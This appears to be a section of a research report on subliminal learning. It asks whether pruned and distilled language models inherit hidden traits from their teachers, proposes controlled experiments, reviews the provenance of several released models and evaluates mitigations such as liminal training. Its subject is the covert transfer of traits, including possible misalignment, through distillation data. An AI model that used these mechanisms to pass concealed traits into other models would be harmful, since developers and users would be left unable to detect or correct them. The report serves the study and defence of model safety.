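Researchers can't use the released Minitron models alone to test whether a pruned student picks up hidden traits from its teacher. The models' actual teacher was probably a corrected version of Llama 3.1 8B, and outsiders can't retrain a comparison model on exactly the same data. Researchers would have to prune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct themselves, making one student by width and one by depth, and distil each on the original model's logits.

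An NVIDIA tutorial demonstrates both kinds of pruning on Llama 3.1 8B using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That is enough text for a demonstration but far too little to produce a good model. Fifty billion tokens would be more realistic. Training a student with 4.5 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, including those for running the teacher, or roughly 1,500 hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed.

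| Student | What it has in common with the teacher | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All weights | Whether the trait can pass at all |
| Pruned, not retrained | Some weights, unchanged | The effect of pruning alone |
| Pruned, then distilled | Some weights, plus imitation of its outputs | The main question |
| Same shape, random start, then distilled | Imitation of its outputs only | Whether inherited weights matter |
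| Released Minitron width and depth models | Some weights of a corrected version | Whether the result holds for a real product |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Fewer weights, followed by up to 9 trillion tokens of training | Whether it survives heavier pruning and training |
| Unrelated model | No weights and no imitation | Whether the numbers give the trait away to any model |

The decisive comparison is with the random-start student, which has the same shape, vocabulary, teacher and training text as the pruned student and differs only in its starting weights. Without it, we couldn't tell whether a positive result depended on the pruned student's inherited weights, because imitating the teacher's logits for billions of tokens might make a student similar enough to pick up the trait whatever weights it started with. The unrelated model can't resolve this because it differs from the pruned student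 in almost every way.

However, the random-start student will probably still be weaker after 50 billion tokens, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and Tang and colleagues found that immature models can be poor at acquiring traits. Researchers should therefore compare the students twice, once after the same number of tokens and once at the same KL divergence from the teacher, using an earlier checkpoint of the pruned student for the second comparison. If the pruned student acquires more of the trait both times, a difference in general ability is a less likely explanation.

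Another safeguard is to train each distilled student on numbers generated by a copy of itself that has been prompted to show the trait. Because the student and the copy have identical weights, this measures how readily the student acquires the trait under the best conditions. Suppose the pruned student gains 40 points from its own copy and 12 from the 8B teacher, while the random-start student gains 20 and 2. The 8B teacher is then 30% as effective as a copy for the pruned student, but only 10% as effective for the random-start student. If a student gains nothing even from its own copy, we can conclude little about inherited weights from its failure to learn from the 8B model.

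Among five Pythia-410M models with different random seeds, only two were good at passing on or acquiring a tendency to write about entertainment. A single random-start student could also be bad at acquiring traits because of its seed, so training two or three would be better.

A freshly pruned student can't write usable numbers or answer questions, but researchers can still measure the probability it gives to each animal. They can also compare its first gradient step on the trait numbers with its first step on the control numbers. If they fine-tune the trait into a second teacher, they know exactly how each weight changed, and can check whether the difference between the two steps points towards the change in the weights that pruning kept. This would directly test the theory section's derivation for pruned students.

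The released Minitron models are base models, which can't be relied on to follow a system prompt. Testing them requires a teacher fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and prompts that are unfinished sentences instead of questions, as in the Pythia experiments.

### Reading the results

In the table, "yes" means that the student acquired clearly more of the trait than its control did.

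| Copy of the teacher | Pruned and distilled | Random start | Unrelated | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | Inherited weights make the transfer possible |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Imitating the teacher is enough, whatever the starting weights |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | The numbers contain a signal that any model can learn |
| yes | no | no | no | Pruning or later training removed the necessary match |
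| no | any | any | any | The set-up doesn't work, so the other results can't be interpreted |

The second pattern would have the widest consequences, because developers also distil models that start from random weights. A check for a shared base would not reveal the risk to any of them.

If the finished pruned student does not shift towards the trait when it trains on the numbers, testing the freshly pruned model can help explain why. If the freshly pruned model does shift, recovery distillation has probably moved the student too far from its teacher. If neither shifts, pruning itself is the more likely cause, although the damage to a freshly pruned model makes a negative result hard to trust.

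Real results will probably fall between these patterns. If, for example, a pruned student gains 12 points and a random-start student gains 4, imitation accounts for some of the transfer and inherited weights for the rest. The difference between the two gains is therefore more informative than whether each is statistically significant.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

A negative result could also come from the way the students are trained. LoRA's add-on to each original weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two much narrower matrices, $B$ and $A$:

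$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many, so LoRA can change the matrix in only a few directions. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, and full fine-tuning removes the restriction.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences at a range of ranks, using the same learning rate for each. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal.

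| Rank | Cat | Wolf | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 22.0% | 2.1% |

Transfer rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases, and full fine-tuning fails to produce it. These two results led Nief and colleagues to call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact.

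Later runs on the same model point to the learning rate and the amount of data instead. Nief and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so lower ranks need higher learning rates. Once each rank has its own learning rate, the lowest ranks pass on the cat preference too. Rank 256 and full fine-tuning still stay at the baseline at every learning rate when there are only 10,000 sequences. But with 250,000 sequences, every rank passes on preferences for owls and dogs, and full fine-tuning approaches the same level as the number of sequences grows towards a million. The sequences have to be different ones, because at high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences transfer less than two passes through 25,800.

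Subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA, but LoRA makes it visible with far less data. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 sequences is too weak a test to show that a pruned student is safe from it. All of these runs used Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama models may need different amounts of data.

Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. AdamW worked for both groups, so it is the safer choice of optimizer.

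The main runs could use LoRA with at least 30,000 number sequences. A fair way to set the LoRA rank and learning rate is to tune them for each student on numbers generated by a prompted copy of that student, then keep them fixed when the student trains on the 8B teacher's numbers. This gives each student suitable settings and prevents experimenters from choosing settings that produce the result they want. Experimenters should then repeat the test on the most important students, using full fine-tuning on up to a million sequences, because recovery distillation normally trains every weight.

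Researchers should check that each student still writes coherently, because aggressive settings can leave a model writing numbers or nonsense when asked for a story. They should also record the probability of the animal's name as well as sampled answers. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose from the beginning, but the model almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, because common sampling settings exclude all but the most likely tokens.

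### Matching the prompts

A student can acquire a trait but show it only when the test resembles the training. Nief and colleagues trained students on wolf numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. At rank 32, the students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt, 12.9% with an empty prompt, and 19.9% under a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT.

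Even the 19.9% may not be due to transfer. Students trained with an empty prompt named wolves in 15.5% to 19.1% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt, with little difference between ranks. This suggests that the prompt itself makes wolves a more common answer, so each test prompt needs its own baseline and control students.

The learned change is concentrated at words that appear in both training and testing. Most of the preference for cats and eagles remained when Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen", but it largely disappeared when they switched it on everywhere except that word. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the highest wolf score to 75.8%, while with a prompt containing only "You are helpful", the score never exceeded 13.4%.

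In the proposed experiment, researchers should train and test every instruction-following student with the same prompt, then test it with a second prompt to see whether the trait generalizes. If they used each model's default prompt instead, they could easily mistake an effect of the prompts for an effect of the weights.

The base models need a separate pilot because success with the Instruct version of Llama doesn't guarantee success with the base version. In Qwen, the effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Such markers aren't always necessary, since the Pythia students acquired preferences without them.

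### Drift and related traits

Training on numbers changes a model's answers even when the teacher has no trait to pass on. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on numbers from a teacher with a different favourite colour. Before training, the model gave blue 88.5% of the probability it assigned to the 30 colours. After 43 training steps, blue was less likely in 29 of the 30 students, and most other colours were more likely. Comparing the students with the untrained model would have suggested that nearly every teacher had passed on its colour.

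Drift can also hide transfer. When Blank and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, the share of answers in which the student named tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%. Training on ordinary numbers might have lowered it even further, but checking this requires a control student.

A student may also acquire a neighbour of the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong measured this with a matrix that has a row for every teacher trait $z$ and a column for every possible answer $z'$:

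$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

Each entry is the change in an answer's log-probability, averaged over ten questions $q$. They filled in such matrices for cities, animals and colours, using several kinds of training data and five models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 508 of those cases that answer was closely related to the trait. Every student started as a copy of its teacher's original model.

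The student of a teacher that preferred vermilion became about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" and 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet", but only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". A test that looked only for "vermilion" would have found almost no effect. Searching answers for an exact word causes similar mistakes. Nief and colleagues' wolf students often named the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" misses.

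If pruning distorts the direction that represents owls, the result might lie closer to eagles or to birds in general. This is speculation, but it is a good reason to measure preferences for related animals as well as for the one the teacher prefers, particularly in pruned students.

A confusion matrix handles both drift and related traits. Researchers train one student per animal, then measure how much every animal's score changed in every student. This invented example gives the changes in percentage points:

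| Teacher's animal | Owl answers | Dog answers | Shark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | +5 | +6 | +1 |
| Dog | +1 | +10 | +1 |
| Shark | +1 | +6 | +5 |

The dog student's gain of 10 points looks like the strongest transfer, but the other two students also gained 6 points for dogs. After subtracting this shared drift, every teacher's animal gained 4 points. A simple statistical model makes the same correction:

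$$y_{ij}=\mu+r_i+c_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the change in how often a student names animal $j$ when its teacher preferred animal $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The row effect $r_i$ accounts for a student naming all the listed animals more often, and the column effect $c_j$ accounts for an animal becoming more popular in every student. The bracket equals 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the transfer specific to the teacher's animal and is 4 points in the example.

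The proposed experiment would produce one matrix for each student design, and researchers would compare the values of $\gamma$. The animals should be unrelated, since transfer from owls to eagles would raise an off-diagonal entry and make $\gamma$ look smaller. Related animals can go in extra columns excluded from the main calculation. Reporting the whole matrix prevents researchers from leaving out animals that showed no transfer.

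The test should include some questions to which the target animal is the wrong answer, because a student that says "owl" in response to everything has acquired something other than a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model name the target animal even when they asked for its least favourite. Tang and colleagues checked arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal's name would make no sense.

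### How many answers and how many runs

Suppose the control student names owls in 5% of answers and the pruned student in 7%. The gap is about the size of the typical gains between different Pythia models. The number of answers needed from each student is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.0475+0.0651)}{0.02^2}\approx2{,}200$$

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 50 versions of the question, 2,200 answers means 44 per version. A test with only a few hundred answers would usually miss the effect. Even 2,200 may be too few, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

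This calculation covers only these two students, and training them again on new numbers could give quite different results. In the Qwen2.5-7B test at the start of this section, the average over six runs was 67.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. This implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between runs, while the sampling error from 5,000 answers would be only about 0.7 points. Collecting more answers from one student would not reduce the variation between runs, which is the larger source of error.

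If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference researchers want to detect, each group needs about

$$n_{\text{runs}}=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2\approx15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 18 points across runs, detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 13 runs per group. Six runs per group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 29 points. Runs probably vary less when transfer is weak. If the standard deviation were 2 points, detecting the difference between 5% and 7% would take about 16 runs per group.

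Each run of a student design should use a newly generated set of numbers. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seed used in training, so retraining on the same numbers would make the results look more consistent than they are. Giving every design the same 16 sets lets researchers compare designs within each set, which removes some of the variation.

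Each run by Nief and colleagues took just under an hour on one GPU, including generating 10,000 sequences. At that rate, testing ten student designs with 16 runs for each of five animals and one control would take about 960 GPU-hours, or roughly three times that with 30,000 sequences. Distilling the two pruned students and a random-start twin for each would take about 6,000 GPU-hours.

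## Assessing the released models

A basic owl test on a pruned student is a small fine-tuning job that fits on a single GPU, but most people who download a model will never run one. The developers' own documents are a cheaper place to start. They at least partly answer four questions about where a student's traits could have come from:

1. Was the teacher still a base model, trained only to predict text, or had its developer already post-trained it? Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and developers use it to add traits such as refusal on purpose. The answer can differ between the model that supplied the weights and the one that supplied the logits.
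2. How long did the student train after pruning? More tokens give it more opportunity to move away from the weights it inherited.
3. Which model wrote or scored the data for the student's own post-training? A trait can come from that model even if it is unrelated to the teacher.
4. Does anyone later fine-tune the student on outputs of the model it came from? This is the closest match to the owl experiments, and it can happen long after release.

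The table below covers the three families discussed so far and three newer models. Kinas and colleagues made Bielik-Minitron-7B, which specializes in Polish, by pruning the 11-billion-parameter Bielik-11B-v3.0. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, which the South Korean telecoms company KT made by pruning an 11.5-billion-parameter model to about 5 billion parameters and then to 2.3 billion. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* (2026) describes the most recent of the three, which came out in March 2026.

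| Student | Model that supplied the weights | Model that supplied the logits | Training after pruning | Source of post-training data | Later training on a relative's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama 3.1 8B base, probably corrected | The same, corrected | 94 billion tokens | Models not named | None documented |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B, version not stated | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, versions not stated | Up to 9 trillion tokens | People and unnamed models | Yes, in public tutorials for the 1B |
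| Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 3.1 base | Mistral Small 3.1, version unclear | 1 to 3 trillion tokens | Logits from Mistral Medium 3, unnamed reward model | Possibly, for the 3B reasoning model |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Bielik-11B-v3.0 base | The same | 8,000 steps, tokens not stated | Pipeline modelled on the parent's | None documented |
| Mi:dm 2.0 Mini | Mi:dm 2.0 Base, through a 5B model | Mi:dm 2.0 Base and the 5B model | Tokens not stated | Preference labels from people or AI | None documented |
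| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Nemotron Nano 9B v2, post-trained | The same | 213 billion tokens | NVIDIA's Nemotron-Post-Training-v3 collection | None documented |

### Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B

NVIDIA started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the student's weights nor the logits it was trained on came from the assistant that Meta built on that version. A base model can still favour some animals over others, but Meta had not yet trained this one to refuse requests or hold a conversation.

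NVIDIA then post-trained the students itself. It fine-tuned them on maths and code, then on instructions, and finished with two rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization, which uses a reward model's scores to teach a student which of two answers is better. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* does not name the models that wrote or scored this data.

This gap matters because post-training changed the students a great deal. On GSM8K, the width-pruned student went from 41.2% to 79.8% and the depth-pruned one from 16.8% to 71.1%, though the tests were not identical, since only the prompts for the earlier scores included worked examples. If a model from the Llama 3.1 8B family wrote some of the answers, NVIDIA may already have run something like the owl experiment without intending to. If an unrelated model wrote them, any traits passed on through the answers have nothing to do with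 pruning.

NVIDIA built a reasoning model on the width-pruned student and says it trained this model further for reasoning, chat preferences and tool use. It lists the Llama-Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset as a source. Anyone who finds an odd trait in this model would have to trace the origin of that dataset before attributing the trait to the 8B teacher.

Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B is one of the better candidates for subliminal learning, because it started with about 56% of its teacher's weights and then had fairly short recovery training. However, the teacher probably didn't yet have the traits that matter most for safety. The main risk would come later, if someone gives a trait to the corrected 8B model or a close relative and then trains the student on that model's outputs.

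### Llama 3.2 1B and 3B

Meta discloses less. Its model card does not specify whether the logits came from the base or the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The base versions seem more likely, since Meta used the logits during pretraining.

The card gives one clue about how much of the training used both teachers. Meta spent 830,000 GPU-hours training the two students and 86,000 generating logits. At 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 86,000 hours is enough for both teachers to process about 0.8 trillion tokens, or about 2 trillion at full speed. The 8B model alone could have processed about 7.6 trillion at the lower speed. So unless Meta used a method that needed much less compute, the students did not learn from both teachers on most of their 9 trillion tokens. They may have had ordinary next-token training for much of that time, which would have let them diverge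 more from their parent. Or they may have learned mainly from the 8B model, which would have kept their outputs closer to the parent's.

In each of several rounds of post-training, Meta used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers). For safety training, it combined human-written data from vendors with synthetic data, and used classifiers based on language models to select prompts and responses. Meta does not name the models that generated or selected the data.

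Llama 3.2 1B is the only one of these students with public instructions for training it on its ancestor's outputs. A PyTorch tutorial from November 2024 shows how to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on instructions and answers, then distil its logits into Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a single GPU. NVIDIA's *knowledge distillation* guide has a ready-made example with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, presumably Llama 3.2 3B, a close relative of the 1B model.

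PyTorch's recipe raised the student's accuracy on HellaSwag only from 45.2% to 46.0%, no better than fine-tuning on the text alone. Training only on the teacher's logits, without the reference answers, raised it to 46.4% and also gave the best score on a test of common sense. A user who follows these results will therefore give the teacher's probabilities as much weight as possible. The recipe also fine-tunes the teacher first, so the teacher could acquire a new trait then and immediately pass it on to the student.

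Neither student is a strong candidate for subliminal learning through number lists, but the 3B model is a better candidate than the 1B, which has three layers that no longer match the parent. The tutorials create a more immediate risk, which hardly depends on inherited weights. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a simple preference through soft labels, even to an unrelated model.

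Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It decided that this testing also covered the 1B and 3B models because it considers them "smaller and less capable derivatives". That is reasonable for a dangerous ability that shrinks with the model, but not for a trait, because a small student can acquire a trait that its ancestors never had. Meta also warns that systems built on smaller models will have a different alignment profile.

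### Ministral 3

Mistral pruned the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, but it is less clear which version taught the students. *Ministral 3* describes the parent as a base model but names the teacher only as "Mistral Small 3.1". In Mistral's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter student, a post-trained teacher gave much better results than the base version in maths and code, slightly but consistently better results on tasks involving images, and almost the same results in general knowledge.

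The benchmark results are some evidence that Mistral acted on this finding. The parent scored 55.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the three pruned students scored from 60.1% to 67.6% before any post-training of their own. A post-trained teacher would explain this, but so would training data with plenty of maths. If the teacher was post-trained, the students started with weights from a model without an assistant's traits, then were trained on a trillion tokens or more to imitate a model that already had them.

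For the Instruct models, Mistral fine-tuned the students on logits from Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model that had been a worse teacher than the parent during pretraining. It also compared two internal versions of Medium 3, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with preference tuning as well. The preference-tuned version always produced substantially better students, and they stayed ahead even after their own preference tuning. Evidently a student can retain some effects of its teacher's preference tuning through further training. This need not involve a hidden signal, since the student learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities on the same tasks where the effects of that tuning are visible.

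*Ministral 3* does not explain how Mistral Medium 3 is related to Mistral Small 3.1. The two probably share a vocabulary, because matching logits normally requires it, but models can share a vocabulary without sharing any weights. The paper also refers to the post-training teacher as Medium 3 in one place and Medium 3.1 in another. If Medium 3 and Small 3.1 came from a common checkpoint, the weights that the Instruct models inherited from Small 3.1 might have helped Medium 3's traits transfer, but this is unlikely if the two are unrelated.

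Two other models could have influenced the students. After fine-tuning, each Instruct model generates pairs of answers and a reward model picks the better one, but Mistral does not explain where the reward model came from. Mistral also trained the 3B reasoning model on logits from Magistral Small 1.2, because the 3B model had been repetitive and too wordy. Magistral's name suggests that it is a reasoning model built on the Mistral Small line. If so, the 3B model was fine-tuned on the outputs of a post-trained relative of its parent, and inherited weights would matter most in that situation.

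Mistral also does not break down the 1 to 3 trillion tokens by model. Regardless, the smallest student has changed the most because it comes at the end of the chain. If the Ministral models can acquire hidden traits from the 24B parent, the 14B model is the most likely to do so. But an odd trait in an Instruct model is more likely to have come from Mistral Medium 3 or the reward model.

### The newer pruned models

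Bielik-Minitron-7B may be the best candidate in the table. It has 67% as many parameters as its parent and keeps all 4,096 hidden channels, so pruning did not disturb their arrangement. Kinas and colleagues removed 10 of the 50 layers and about a fifth of the neurons in each remaining layer. The parent, frozen and uncorrected, was also the teacher, so an owl test on this pair would avoid the uncertainty about the teacher version that complicates tests on NVIDIA's Llama students. Recovery distillation was also short. Each run took two to three days on 16 H200 chips, which is enough for about 25 billion tokens at 40% of peak speed.

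Kinas and colleagues also raised the temperature during distillation, dividing the logits by a constant before computing probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. If a teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.3% and one other token the remaining 99.7%, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "owl" to about 5%. They did this to preserve fine distinctions in Polish, but it could also amplify a teacher's weak preferences.

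After distillation, the student goes through a post-training pipeline designed to mirror the parent's. The two models could therefore share a trait simply because their post-training was similar.

Mi:dm 2.0 Mini is a weaker candidate. It keeps all 48 of its parent's layers, but KT cut the hidden channels from 4,096 to 1,792 and the MLP neurons per layer from 14,336 to 4,608. This leaves its MLPs with 14% as many weights as the parent's, the same share as in Llama 3.2 1B. The training compute KT reports corresponds to at most about 330 billion tokens, far fewer than Meta used, so more of the inherited structure may have survived.

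Nemotron 3 Nano 4B differs from the other cases because its parent was a finished reasoning model. NVIDIA kept 42 of the parent's 56 layers, 70% of its hidden channels and 80% of the neurons in each MLP layer. The student then trained on the parent's logits for 63 billion tokens, about 70% of them from post-training data, and for another 150 billion tokens of longer texts. NVIDIA wanted the student to inherit its parent's reasoning ability, but the same process could easily pass on the parent's other traits too, mostly through visible rather than hidden transfer.

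Later training could still have changed those traits. After distillation, NVIDIA used two stages of supervised fine-tuning, the second of which reinforced safety behaviour, and then reinforcement learning. If the finished student refuses the same requests as its parent, it may have inherited the behaviour or learned it again during this later training.

### What developers can do

The simplest precaution is to prune and distil a base model before post-training it. A base teacher has no assistant's traits to pass on through weights, logits or text. But Mistral got better results with post-trained teachers, which gives developers a reason to use them. NVIDIA used base teachers for its Llama students but later used a finished reasoning model for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Developers who use a post-trained teacher should at least test it for unwanted traits first, because the student will probably acquire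 any that show in the teacher's answers.

Another option is to get later training data from a model unrelated to the student's teacher. Judging by the experiments with number lists, this should greatly reduce hidden transfer if the student trains only on text. It offers much less protection with soft labels. Common tools for soft-label training, including PyTorch's recipe, also require both models to use the same tokenizer, so the easiest teacher to use is often a related model, which is the kind most likely to pass on hidden traits.

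Keeping better records would take developers very little effort. A useful record would list the exact checkpoint that was pruned, the parts removed, the model that produced the logits at each stage, the number of tokens, and the models that wrote or scored the post-training data. For Ministral, it would also have to include the rotation that Mistral applied to the hidden channels. Existing records can be badly misleading. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* describes the model as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA" and, a few sentences later, as compressed from Nemotron Nano 9B v2. A user who read only the first description would conclude that the model had no parent from which it could have inherited traits.

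Finally, developers can change the training itself. In Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, the proposed method is "liminal training", which penalizes a student for moving away from its starting behaviour early in fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

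Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the teacher's text, and $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{student}}$ are the student's probabilities before fine-tuning and at the current step. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to 0. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using number lists and step-by-step solutions to maths problems from teachers with a favourite animal. The table gives changes from the model before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

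| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the animal, number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of the animal, maths solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K accuracy, average of five models | +23.0 | +22.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy, Llama 3 8B | +34.8 | +27.5 |

On average, the method removed most of the unwanted trait and reduced accuracy by less than one point, but Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points, about a fifth of what it would have gained. Some models also still acquired part of the trait. Gemma 3 4B's animal preference rose by 4.1 points after training on the maths solutions, compared with 13.3 without the method. Each training step needs an extra pass through the model and memory for a second set of logits. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the layers worked less consistently, and stopping training early did not prevent transfer.

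The timing of the penalty mattered in another test, in which a teacher solved maths problems in French and the student was then questioned in English. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of French answers from 5.5% to 74.6%. Liminal training kept it at 5.5%, but GSM8K accuracy reached only 51.8%, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the penalty only during the first pass was a better compromise, with 7.3% French answers and 56.4% accuracy. Applying it only during the last pass was worse on both measures, with 39.1% French answers and 42.0% accuracy. Because the French was visible in the teacher's solutions, the test concerns unwanted imitation in general rather than hidden signals.

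Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so their work doesn't establish whether the method would stop it. The same kind of penalty barely reduced transfer in Kitkana and Arora's MNIST experiments, which is a reason for caution.

None of these students was pruned, and liminal training would not suit recovery distillation. A freshly pruned student can barely write, so penalising changes from its starting behaviour would preserve the damage that distillation is supposed to repair. The method makes more sense for a finished student that someone wants to fine-tune on its ancestor's outputs, as in the Llama 3.2 tutorials. Even then, it can only keep out new traits, because any trait the student already got from its parent is part of the starting behaviour that the penalty would help to preserve.
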